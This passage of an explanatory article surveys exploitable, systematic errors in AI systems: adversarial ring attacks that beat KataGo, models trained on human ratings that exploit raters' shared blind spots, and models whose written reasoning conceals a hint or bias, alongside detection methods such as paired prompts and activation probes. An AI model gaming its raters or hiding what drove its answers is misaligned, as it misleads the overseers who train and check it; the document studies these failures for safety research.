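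Dragonevskiy acknowledges that this pattern fits the theorem but doesn't confirm it, because he found it after the planned test had failed. The two formats also differed in language, so a model that was weaker in Russian than in English could produce the same gap.

### Training against a bettor

Dragonevskiy next trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to avoid guaranteed losses to a bettor. A control version learned only to answer factual questions. The other version also received a penalty equal to the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting on an event and its negation, or on the same claim in two formats.

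On new claims, the median score for event-and-negation conflicts fell to 0.003, compared with 0.331 for the control. But two of the four runs collapsed, and their accuracy on questions that required a chain of comparisons fell to chance. Dragonevskiy found that the collapsed models either gave every claim a credence of 0.5 or gave extreme credences that agreed with each other but not with the facts. Both patterns avoid the bettor's penalty, which depends only on whether the credences agree with each other.

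In the next experiment, he added a Brier score on claims with known answers, so that the model also lost points for inaccurate credences. He also reduced the weight of the bettor's penalty and kept the best version from each run. To separate the effects, he later trained a version with the Brier score but no bettor:

| Training | Event and negation, median | Same claim in two formats, average |
|---|---|---|
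| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Factual questions only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Questions and Brier score | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Questions, Brier score and bettor | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

Reducing conflicts between formats required the bettor, but the Brier score alone removed more than half of the conflict between events and their negations. Accuracy on new facts was 84.8% with the bettor and 83.2% with factual questions only, so improving coherence did not reduce accuracy. Eight of the ten runs met his standard for stability. The Brier score is a plausible reason, since four runs with the original, heavier penalty also did well once he added the score. But keeping the best version of each run may also have helped.

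In these experiments, a program calculated the best bets exactly. Dragonevskiy also trained a small neural network to find them among decoys that offered no guaranteed profit. The network learned to put 75% of its budget on the bets that did guarantee a profit, up from about 50%. Training against it reduced incoherence about as well as training against the exact program. The method also worked on Phi-3.5, a model from another family.

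The results were less stable with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Conflicts between its beliefs about an event and the event's negation almost disappeared, but in one of four runs its accuracy on facts fell to 51%. Four later runs with adjusted settings had no such drop, but four runs are too few to show that the problem is solved.

The larger Qwen models also show that a good coherence score can be misleading. Even before this training, the 7-billion-parameter version gave nearly all claims a credence close to 0 or 1, although some were about invented objects it could not have known about. If a model gives a claim a credence of 1 and its negation 0, those credences are perfectly coherent whether or not the claim is true. Dragonevskiy concludes that part of the apparent improvement in coherence with model size was unfounded confidence. SmolLM3, by contrast, was much more confident about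 real facts than about invented ones.

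## Stable errors found by opponents and by training

A bettor can guarantee a profit only from credences that conflict with each other, but a training process or an opponent in a game can exploit many other kinds of error. The error only has to recur whenever the same conditions do, and the opponent or training process has to search for those conditions and gain by finding them.

Suppose two programs are each 99.9% reliable in ordinary use. The first fails in one situation out of every thousand, and always in the same ones. Someone who tries situations at random has a 95% chance of finding a failure within 3,000 attempts, and can then repeat it at will. The second fails at random in one attempt out of every thousand, whatever the situation. The searcher finds its failures just as quickly but gains nothing from them, because the program will almost certainly handle the same situation correctly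 next time.

Reinforcement learning can exploit a scorer's repeated mistake just as an opponent can, even without any intent to find it. This is one way Goodhart's law operates.

### KataGo and the ring

The clearest example comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an enemy group by occupying all its liberties, so judging a position depends on counting them correctly.

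KataGo, a free Go program that David Wu published in 2019, is far stronger than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. KataGo learned by playing against itself.

Self-play may leave a program open to exploitation, because two copies with the same blind spot may never punish the mistakes it causes. Idealised versions of self-play do lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

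In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary started from random play and learned only from its own moves. It could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's response to a position, but had no access to the network's internal numbers. A random player would never beat KataGo at full strength, so the adversary trained first against early versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it improved.

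When KataGo played without search, the first adversary won 99.9% of games because KataGo passed too early and lost under the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues added a rule against early passing and trained a new adversary, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then captured the whole ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

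| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, so more search is not a practical defence. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and the adversary still loses to amateurs.

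People can also use the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it from the adversary's games and played it without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on a popular Go server, according to *Human games*, the project's collection of these matches. In the other game, Pelrine captured the ring but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a professional unbeatable.

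Other programs had the same weakness. Pelrine won six of nine games against one of them, Leela Zero. The adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero using the same trick.

### Why the program misjudged rings

David Wu proposed an explanation in the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer passes information only between neighbouring points on the board. The easiest way for such a network to count a group's liberties is to pass a running total from stone to stone, with each stone adding its own.

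In a line of twelve stones, each touching one liberty of its own, the total number of liberties correctly reaches 12 at the end of the line. If the line closes into a ring, the total can go round again and reach 24. A group that is close to capture would then look safe. To avoid this, the network would have to keep track of which stones it had already counted, which is harder to learn.

Wu estimated that large rings that are not already safe for other reasons occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. The shortcut would therefore work in the rest, and training would do little to replace it. Rearranging the stones in a problem position so that the ring no longer closed consistently eliminated KataGo's misjudgment, even if the enemy group inside was still surrounded. Wu was more than 70% confident that the network's design and the rarity of rings together explained most of the problem.

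Later experiments cast doubt on the importance of the network's design. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can directly relate distant points on the board. The program reached a professional level but still lost to ring attacks. The team concluded that self-play was a likely remaining cause, because a program that plays only against itself may stop exploring.

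Self-play doesn't seem to be necessary either. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. When games started from ring positions, the purely convolutional network lost about 70% of them to the adversary. The network was small, so general weakness may account for some of these losses. But large rings are also rare in human games, and rarity is the only factor all three cases share.

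### Defences and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a ring attack already under way. This worked against the original adversary, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo that used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

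Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences, each time with an adversary trained against the defended program:

| Defence | Defender's visits per move | Games won by the new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in self-play, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in self-play, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
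| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

In the nine-round defence, the researchers alternated between training an adversary to beat the program and training the program to beat that adversary. With a moderate amount of search, the final program rarely lost to any earlier adversary. The last adversary still beat it in 42% of games, after using about a quarter as much computation as the defender.

The new attacks were mostly variations on the ring, differing in its size or the stones inside it. People find these differences minor and can defend against all the variations about equally well. The programs had learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general rule.

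One adversary exploited a different weakness by setting up a position in which KataGo gave away two stones and then needed to recapture, but Go's rule against repeating an earlier board position made the recapture illegal. KataGo made this mistake even though its network receives information about which moves the rule forbids. The adversary won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but did worse when KataGo searched more.

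The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary against the nine-round program, without access to the earlier rounds. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the defender's computation, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. They think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually remove the vulnerability, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them.

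Ju and colleagues reported a larger improvement from a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. It lost 23.91% of games from ring positions, compared with 70.44% for the purely convolutional network. The test used 720 games from 24 prepared openings against the original adversary. Earlier defences also did well against that adversary but failed against new ones, so the result doesn't show how the mixed network would do against an opponent trained to beat it.

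KataGo is much harder to beat in ordinary play. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start. Shin had studied the program for months, and many experts had thought that winning even one game would be a good result. In the deciding game he concentrated on securing territory, and the newspaper's account mentions no ring attack. Shin needed two extra stones to win in the normal way, while Pelrine could give a similar program nine and still win with the ring attack. The comparison is rough because the programs and their settings differed, but the gap is very large. David Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

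### The Achilles heel hypothesis

Two years before the ring attack, Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, argued that even a superintelligent system could have a lasting weakness of this kind. His Achilles heel hypothesis holds that an agent can be very successful at reaching its goals and still make obviously bad decisions in adversarial situations. An Achilles heel must have four properties:

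- design or training can introduce it;
- it stays in the system over time;
- it causes failures in unusual situations;
- it does little or no harm in typical ones.

Casper's examples come from decision theory. In one, a predictor offers an agent two boxes. The predictor has put a loss of $1 in the box it expects the agent to choose and $3 in the other. The agent follows causal decision theory, so it compares what its actions would cause and treats the contents of the boxes as already settled.

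If the agent thinks there is a probability p that the loss is in box A, it values the boxes as follows:

Value of A = −p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 4p

Value of B = 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1

These two values add up to $2 whatever p is, so at least one box looks worth $1 or more, and the agent plays. But if the predictor is always right, the agent loses $1 every round while expecting to gain at least $1. The same agent may do very well in everyday decisions, where nobody predicts its choices.

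Casper counts a system's willingness to be switched off as an Achilles heel, because being switched off usually scores badly by the system's own goals. But he doesn't regard every Achilles heel as a defect, and people might want to build in such a weakness as a safeguard.

KataGo's weakness has all four properties. It arose in training, survived years of further self-play, caused almost certain defeat against the right opponent and had little effect on normal games. It persisted in altered forms even after developers started to train against it. Robustness should also be relatively easy to achieve in Go, since the rules are fixed, an opponent can only place stones or pass, and the purpose of training is to withstand opponents.

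KataGo's error still only partly matches Casper's hypothesis. His examples concern mistaken principles for making decisions, while KataGo seems to have misjudged the board and then chosen sensibly based on that judgment. KataGo is also a narrow program that does not learn between games, so it can keep losing to the same trick. A more general agent might notice after a few losses that something was wrong and change its play. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program while an opponent is looking for weaknesses, which would give a Go program some of this ability.

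The hypothesis is only that highly capable agents can have such weaknesses, not that most of them will. Casper says it would be refuted if systems with human-level general intelligence could rarely or never be built with these weaknesses. The Go results can't settle that question, but they refute the simpler idea that much better average performance automatically removes bad failures.

### Errors that human raters share

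Human raters, like KataGo, have some stable errors. When developers train a language model on human ratings, the model gets a higher score for any answer the raters approve, including one they approve by mistake. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from FAR.AI, a research organisation that also worked on the Go attacks, makes this argument in general terms. It divides the training set-up into a main system and helpers, such as reward models, that train or check it. If a helper's feedback is the training signal, the main system can do well at its task by exploiting the helper's errors.

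The essay points out that the "adversary" here may be just the standard procedure that adjusts a model's parameters in small steps. Human raters can correct a reward model when they notice its errors, but the main system may exploit those errors faster than people can fix them, or learn to produce answers that fool the raters too. This is an argument, and the essay's risk ratings for different training methods are the researchers' judgments, not measurements of raters.

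The harm from raters' mistakes depends more on their pattern than on their number. Suppose raters compare a right answer with a wrong one, and every rater has a 20% chance of a random mistake on every question. The right answer wins 80% of comparisons on each question, so with enough ratings a model learns to prefer the right answer on all of them.

A second group makes fewer mistakes but shares a blind spot. These raters choose correctly 90% of the time on most questions, but on one question in ten the wrong answer looks better to nearly everyone, and they choose correctly only 20% of the time:

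| | Random mistakes | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Right choices on ordinary questions | 80% | 90% |
| Right choices on misleading questions | 80% | 20% |
| Right choices overall | 80% | 83% |
| What a model learns with enough ratings | Right answers everywhere | Wrong answers on one question in ten |

The second group is more accurate overall but teaches the model worse behaviour. Hiring more raters from this group would only reinforce the wrong preference, because most of them are wrong on the same questions. If they are misled by something that can be added to any answer, such as a confident tone, training can spread the problem well beyond the original tenth of questions.

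Random mistakes still slow down learning. The earlier experiments on training with automatic scorers showed a similar contrast between random and consistent errors. Those experiments support the mechanism but don't show how large the effect is with human raters.

One group of raters can also share an error that another group doesn't. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comparison of datasets, raters in Chatbot Arena favoured agreement with users' invalid claims, but raters in Community Alignment did not. A developer who used only the Chatbot Arena data might mistake its raters' habit for a general human preference.

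### AISI's formulation of the problem

The research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, sets out the problem of systematic human error more precisely. A model produces text, code or actions, and raters say which outputs they prefer. The agenda then makes these assumptions:

- each output has a true quality that could in principle be known, even if nobody can see it at the time;
- the model knows more about the task than the raters do;
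- the raters may have help from other AI systems, but these are also less expert than the model;
- developers use the raters' judgments to train the model.

AISI treats getting actually good outputs under these conditions as a problem of mechanism design, which means designing the rules of a process so that it gives good results despite the limitations of the people in it. The assumption about true quality matters because without it there would be no difference between a rater's mistake and a rater's preference. The assumption fits code better than poetry, since a program that looks correct will eventually either work or fail.

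The assumption about expertise explains why ordinary quality control may not be enough. A company can usually have a senior rater check a junior rater's work, but if the model knows more than everyone who checks it, the senior rater may have the same blind spot. AISI notes that people often judge experts by surface features such as tone, confidence and crispness. These can be useful clues about human experts, but they become less reliable if training rewards a model for producing them.

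A related problem affects people who audit AI systems for rare misbehaviour. Nearly everything they see is fine, so it is hard to keep paying attention. When they make mistakes as a result, they tend to approve things they should have flagged, so combining the verdicts of many tired auditors would not cancel out the errors.

AISI is also concerned about the errors that remain in a model after training. In *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, it asks how to ensure that random errors do not have "correlations and structure" that could undermine what people intended. A guarantee that a model is wrong in at most 0.1% of cases does not ensure this, because both programs at the start of this section meet that guarantee, but only one has failures that someone could find and repeat.

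### How often ordinary use reaches a hidden fault

One could argue that these faults hardly matter because ordinary use rarely exposes them. KataGo's history partly supports this. Professionals and enthusiasts had used it as an opponent and a teacher since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before they did. A student who reviews a game with KataGo can still rely on its advice in almost every position, and would gain little from a program that handled rings correctly but played slightly worse overall.

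But ordinary use is a poor guide to what happens once someone searches for faults. Rings appeared in fewer than one game in a thousand in ordinary play, but in nearly every game against the adversary. Finding the weakness took a lot of computation, but afterwards a person could exploit it without any more, including against programs the researchers had not trained on. A fault that rarely appears in normal use can therefore become common soon after somebody publishes it.

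The reply is weakest for faults in the judges used to train a model, because training is already a search and nobody has to pay for a separate one. Shapira and colleagues' idealised formula for training on ratings shows how much the strength of the training matters. Suppose one answer in a thousand uses some trick that earns it an undeserved extra point, and all other answers have equal ratings:

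| Strength of training, β | Share of answers that use the trick |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 96% |

The trick stays rare with light training, and the reply holds. After heavy training, nearly all of the model's answers contain a fault that raters would almost never have seen in the original model's answers. The calculation assumes that nobody notices the trick and corrects the ratings during training. That becomes less likely as the trick spreads, unless raters can't see it.

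Training can't reward a trick that never appears among the model's answers, so it may never find some faults. But training can also reach a fault in stages, which makes this protection weaker than it seems. The Go adversary could not have beaten full-strength KataGo at the start, but it learned to by beating weaker versions first.

Other uses of a flawed judge create less pressure to exploit it. The FAR.AI essay describes imitation learning as relatively safe, because a model trained to copy examples isn't rewarded for impressing a judge. The same applies to a test that developers use only to evaluate a finished model. But using the results to decide when to stop training or which settings to change brings back some of that pressure, even though the model never receives its score directly.

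FAR.AI's standard for practical robustness also depends on how much damage a fault can do. An AI system could meet the standard even if others could permanently trick it into giving up 10% more in a trade, as long as nobody could use its errors to cause a catastrophe. In 2023, FAR.AI's researchers gave a 20% chance that AI would meet this standard before it transformed society, a 45% chance that it would do so only afterwards, and a 35% chance that it never would.

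## Detecting systematic errors

KataGo's weakness went unnoticed for years because nobody had searched for it. Repeated sampling shows how much a model's answers vary, and arbitrage checks find conflicts between the probabilities it assigns, but a model with stable answers and coherent probabilities can still be wrong. Researchers also compare answers to paired questions, check written reasoning step by step, and examine the model's internal activity.

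Barez and colleagues match common failures of written reasoning to the methods that can detect them:

| Failure | Example | Method |
|---|---|---|
| The model argues for an answer that a bias or hint produced | It favours option B because earlier right answers were all B, but never mentions this | Paired prompts |
| The model corrects an error without mentioning it | It calculates a triangle's longest side as 16, then uses the right value, 13 | Reading the steps |
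| The model leaves a shortcut out of its explanation | It adds 36 and 59 partly by using a memorised pattern, but describes carrying digits | Examining internal activity |

### Paired questions

In a paired test, a model answers the same question twice, with one change that should not affect the answer. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, gave Claude Sonnet 4 pairs of loan applications with identical finances, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion to one version. In one pair, the model approved one version and rejected the other. In its reasoning, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one case and as outweighed by good credit in the other, and it never gave religion as a reason.

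This test needs no answer key, so nobody has to know whether the applicant deserves the loan. If religion is irrelevant, the right decision is the same for both versions, so when the decisions differ, at least one is wrong, though the test doesn't show which. The reversed questions about the river and the salt flat use similar logic, except that the right answer has to change when the question is reversed.

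A single changed decision could be due to chance, so Arcuschin and colleagues built an automatic procedure that tests many pairs. It starts with a set of cases, such as 2,500 loan applications. A language model reads 30 of them, without seeing any decisions, and suggests features that might influence the outcome. For each feature, it writes one version of a case that emphasises the feature and one that removes it. Another model discards features whose two versions also differ in other ways. The model under test makes a decision on each version, and the software counts the pairs in which the two decisions differ.

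Suppose the decision changes in 100 of 1,000 pairs. If this is only noise, about 50 changes should favour each version. A split at least as uneven as 65 to 35 would occur by chance about 0.35% of the time, which would be strong evidence if only one feature were tested. Testing 50 features at the usual 5% level should produce two or three false alarms, so the procedure divides the 5% by the number of features. With 50 features, the limit is 0.1%, and a split of 65 to 35 does not meet it.

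The output is a list of features and the size of each effect. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Arcuschin and colleagues wanted biases that a reader of the model's reasoning would miss, so they dropped any feature that the model cited as a reason in more than 30% of the changed pairs. Claude Sonnet 4 cited religion in 12.4% of them.

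They also tested seven models on hiring decisions, using 1,336 combinations of CV and job description. These are the largest effects that the procedure reported for gender and race, in percentage points:

| Model | Preference for women | Preference for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | none reported | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 | none reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 | none reported |
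| GPT-4.1 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | none reported | 3.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.1 | 3.7 |

A model marked "None reported" may still have been biased. When the procedure left a feature out, it was usually because the model had openly cited it. The size of an effect also depended on how the researchers signalled the feature, which they did by changing pronouns, changing first names, or adding a phrase such as "male Director". For Claude Sonnet 4, the preference for women ranged from 2.8 to 5.1 points across these versions. Some of the smaller effects are uncertain, since a third of all the biases detected had 95% confidence intervals that included zero.

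The test misses errors that affect both versions equally. Suppose a bank accepts debts of up to 40% of income, but the model wrongly applies a limit of 30%. It will reject an applicant at 35% with or without the sentence about religion, so its decisions will be perfectly consistent. A model that rejected everyone would also pass. The overall test can also miss opposite effects that cancel out. If a model favours men for engineering jobs and women for nursing jobs equally often, the changed decisions split evenly and no overall bias appears.

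Paired tests can only find the effects of features that a person or model has selected to vary. People must also decide which features should not matter. QwQ-32B favoured applicants with better Spanish by 4 points. That would be a bias when hiring an accountant who works only in English, but it might be sensible for a job with Spanish-speaking customers. Arcuschin and colleagues leave that judgment to whoever uses the results.

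### Checking the written steps

A step checker reads the question and the model's reasoning, and reports the first wrong step. It can catch the mistaken debt limit if the model writes "the limit is 30%" and the checker has the bank's rules.

To find out what mistakes models make when nobody interferes, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, collected solutions that Qwen and Llama models had written to mathematics problems. They studied 833 solutions from Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems, and 211 from an easier set of school problems. People marked each wrong step and assigned it to one of nine types, settling disagreements by majority vote. The table covers the six types that made up nearly all errors on the harder set, with an invented example of each:

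| Type of error | Example | Share of errors | First wrong step found by Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | Multiples of 4 are even and 6 is even, so 6 is a multiple of 4 | 34.6% | 100% |
| Calculation error | 7 × 8 = 54 | 25.2% | 92% |
| Misinterpretation | Finding the area when the question asks for the perimeter | 13.0% | 94% |
| Wrong translation into symbols | Writing "three less than x" as 3 − x | 11.4% | 76% |
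| Missing condition | Counting zero when the question asks for positive numbers | 10.8% | 42% |
| Inconsistency | Using x = 3 in one step and x = 5 in a later one | 3–5% | 96% |

The other three types (reasoning in circles, drifting away from the question and concluding too early) together made up at most 1.7% of errors. The pattern was similar on the school problems.

Software that rechecked every calculation would catch only about a quarter of the errors on the harder set. Over a third came from misreading the question or setting it up wrongly, so the answer could be wrong even if every later step was correct.

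The last column of the table comes from a separate test, in which Gemini 3 Flash read each solution one step at a time and judged the newest step. It was instructed to ignore guesses such as "maybe X is true" and flag only definite statements, because trying out ideas is a normal part of reasoning. The test also included errors that attackers had provoked, so accuracy on natural mistakes may differ.

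Missing conditions were by far the hardest of these six types to find, and no checker in the study located more than 52% of them. This is probably because a step that ignores a condition can be correct in itself, so the checker has to notice what the step leaves out.

These labels describe what went wrong in one attempt. A calculation error may be a one-off slip or a mistake the model makes every time, and only repeated runs can distinguish the two. A checker may also make the same error as the model and approve the wrong step.

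Slanted judgments are even harder to detect by checking steps. In the loan example, a reviewer could defend either the view that the debt was too high or the view that good credit outweighed it. Neither argument contains an obviously false step, so the bias appears only when someone compares the two. There are also fewer steps to check as models get better at solving hard problems without visible reasoning, a trend the UK AI Security Institute describes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

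### Reading a model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to predict each example's label from its activations. The trained probe then gives each new example a score.

Mirtaheri and Belkin used paired questions to get labels for their probes. They tested Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, algebra, science and common sense. Each model answered every question without a hint, then answered it again with hints pointing to each option in turn. There were three types of hint:

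- a statement that an expert had chosen the option;
- an earlier answer placed in the conversation as if the model had given it, followed by a request to explain;
- a tag in the prompt that marked the option as correct.

Suppose a model answers A without a hint. If a hint points to B and the model switches to B, Mirtaheri and Belkin call its reasoning motivated. If it keeps A, it has resisted the hint. If the hint points to A and the model answers A, it merely agrees with the hint. Someone who sees only the hinted conversation can't easily tell agreement from motivated reasoning, because the answer matches the hint in both cases. The researchers excluded responses that mentioned the expert or the tag, to make sure the probes weren't just detecting an open admission.

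The earlier answer was the most effective hint and the tag the least. Models also switched to the hinted answer more often on common-sense questions than on algebra. They rarely switched to any other option, so the hint probably caused most of the switches.

#### How well the probes worked

When the probes used only the activations from before the reasoning to predict whether a model would follow the hint, their AUC ranged from 65% to 82%. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen motivated case scores higher than a randomly chosen case of another kind, so guessing would give 50%.

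An AUC in this range is useful for screening but too low to establish that a particular answer is motivated. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are motivated, and a probe flags 60% of those and 25% of the rest, which corresponds to an AUC of about 74%. It flags 60 motivated answers and 225 others, so only about one flag in five is correct. The probe could still be worth using if each flag only leads to a second run without the hint.

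Mirtaheri and Belkin compared the probes with GPT-5 nano, a small model that was given the question, the hint, the reasoning, the answer and a description of how the hint worked. It judged whether the answer would have been different without the hint. Probes that used only the activations from before the reasoning were about as good as GPT-5 nano at telling motivated answers from those that merely agreed with the hint. Probes that used the activations at the end of the reasoning were better than GPT-5 nano, by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma and a small one for Llama.

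In one case, Qwen switched its answer from A to B because of a hint in a tag, then argued for B. GPT-5 nano judged the answer independent of the hint, while the probe gave it a score of 0.954 for motivated reasoning. But the comparison was somewhat unfair to GPT-5 nano, which had only instructions, whereas the probes had learned from a large set of labelled examples. A stronger model might also have done better than GPT-5 nano.

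Another probe predicted which option the hint had pointed to. For Qwen on general-knowledge questions with an expert's hint, the probe was right 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning, barely better than chance in the middle, and right 95% of the time near the end. The model seems to return to the hint as it approaches its answer, even when its reasoning never mentions the hint.

#### What a probe may miss

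These results come from small models and explicit hints in multiple-choice questions. A probe needs examples of the error it should detect, so one trained on hints may miss a bias that arises without them. Mirtaheri and Belkin also don't know which features their probes rely on. For example, models may follow hints mainly when they are unsure, and a probe could then score fairly well by detecting uncertainty.

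Choosing training examples carefully can rule out some of these shortcuts. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) uses pairs of sentences that differ only in a term such as "man" or "woman", with 340 pairs each for gender, race, religion and age. Both sentences in a pair mention the same profession, trait or activity, so a probe can't tell them apart by learning which jobs usually go with which group. The set also includes neutral sentences about a "person" or an "individual".

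The labels can be questionable too, since calling every switch "motivated" counts reasonable deference to an expert as an error.

#### Tracing a single answer

Researchers can also trace which parts of a model's internal activity led to a particular output. Anthropic researchers did this in 2025 for the trigonometry problem in which a model invented a cosine to fit the hinted answer, 4. The model was going to multiply the cosine by 5, so it divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8. When the researchers suppressed the internal activity representing the hinted 4, the model became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the hint, the invented cosine changed to match. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the model reached the right answer whatever the hint.

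Such experiments are better evidence of a cause than a probe's score, because researchers change the suspected cause and observe the effect. But each prompt takes a lot of work. In this case, the researchers already had a good idea of what they would find, and they still couldn't explain why the model had attended to the hint.

### When an error looks like a goal

These methods all need a standard for what counts as an error. The standard is clear in arithmetic, where 7 × 8 = 54 is wrong whatever a model's goals are. It is less clear when a choice is an error only if it works against the model's own goals. For example, Claude Sonnet 4's preference for applicants from minority religions might be a flaw in how it assesses loans, or it might reflect a goal of correcting for discrimination.

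Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observing more decisions can't distinguish an agent's systematic errors from its preferences without further assumptions. The paper is about AI systems that learn what people want by watching them, but the proof applies to any agent.

They describe an agent with three objects. The policy, π, specifies what the agent does in every situation. The reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1 and represents the agent's goals. The planner, p, turns goals into behaviour and contains all the agent's biases. An explanation of the agent is a pair (p, R) that produces the observed policy:

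p(R) = π

For any policy π and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to π, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π. So even someone who knew exactly what an agent would do in every situation could not rule out any goal.

#### Five explanations of a lunch

Suppose someone orders salad when choosing lunch a day ahead, but takes cake when standing at the counter. Each of these explanations fits perfectly:

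| Explanation | What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Weak will | Salad | Takes the best option a day ahead and the worst at the counter |
| Bad planning | Cake | Takes the worst option a day ahead and the best at the counter |
| No errors | Salad a day ahead, cake at the counter | Always takes the best option |
| Nothing but errors | Cake a day ahead, salad at the counter | Always takes the worst option |
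| Pure habit | Neither | Takes salad a day ahead and cake at the counter, whatever they are worth |

The third and fourth explanations show the problem most clearly. A person who makes no errors, values cake at 1 and salad at −1, and takes the option with the highest value will choose cake, as will a person who makes only errors, values cake at −1 and salad at 1, and takes the option with the lowest value. In general, a perfect maximizer of R and a perfect minimizer of −R behave identically in every situation, so watching more lunches would not distinguish them.

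An assistant needs to know which explanation is true, because it should hide the cake from a weak-willed person but give more of it to the bad planner. If it always serves salad to someone who values cake at 1 and salad at −1, that person loses 2 compared with the best choice. Serving each food half the time limits the average loss to 1 whichever food the person wants, and no plan guarantees a smaller loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a similar general result that, whatever an assistant does, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss for some possible goal.

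#### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several explanations fit equally well, people usually choose the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Adding two minus signs to a program for (p, R) produces a program for the reversed pair, (−p, −R), so the two programs are almost equally long even though the goals are opposites.

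The explanation based on pure habit is also among the simplest. Any explanation that fits can be run to produce the policy, and a few more lines turn the policy into "does this whatever the options are worth". The habit explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation. These results assume a programming language in which such basic steps are short, since an artificial language could make any explanation short. Counting running time as well as length doesn't solve the problem.

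Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find sensible is much more complex than these. It would have to record the exact strength of every bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and the same person may judge it differently when the order of the questions changes.

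A critic can reply that the sensible explanation might be complex and still be the shortest one that works. If human behaviour results from goals and biases, describing them could be the most compact way to predict it. The habit explanation would then be slightly longer, because it would need that description plus a few more lines. The critic can add that much the same argument as the one being criticised would imply that physicists can't separate the laws of nature from the universe's initial conditions, though most physicists believe they can.

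This is a good objection to the conjecture, but it is much weaker against the reversed goals. If reversing a goal adds five bits to a program, the standard rule for weighing explanations by length makes the reversed version 32 times less likely. But the reversed version might be shorter in another programming language, and the behaviour doesn't show which language to use.

#### Looking inside the agent

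When an agent's behaviour fits more than one goal, its inner workings can sometimes show which goal it has. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has an excellent poker hand, but her opponent Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls, which ends the hand. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that she would probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that she would probably lose. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

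If Alice were a program, researchers could check her code to see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she called because the estimate was high or because it was low. This works only if the parts of the code mean what they seem to mean. Probes and tracing have the same limitation, since researchers must first work out what a pattern of activity represents.

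### Adding assumptions about the agent

Armstrong and Mindermann think inferring goals may still be possible. People routinely judge what others want and where others go wrong, and their judgements often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. An AI system could start from similar assumptions.

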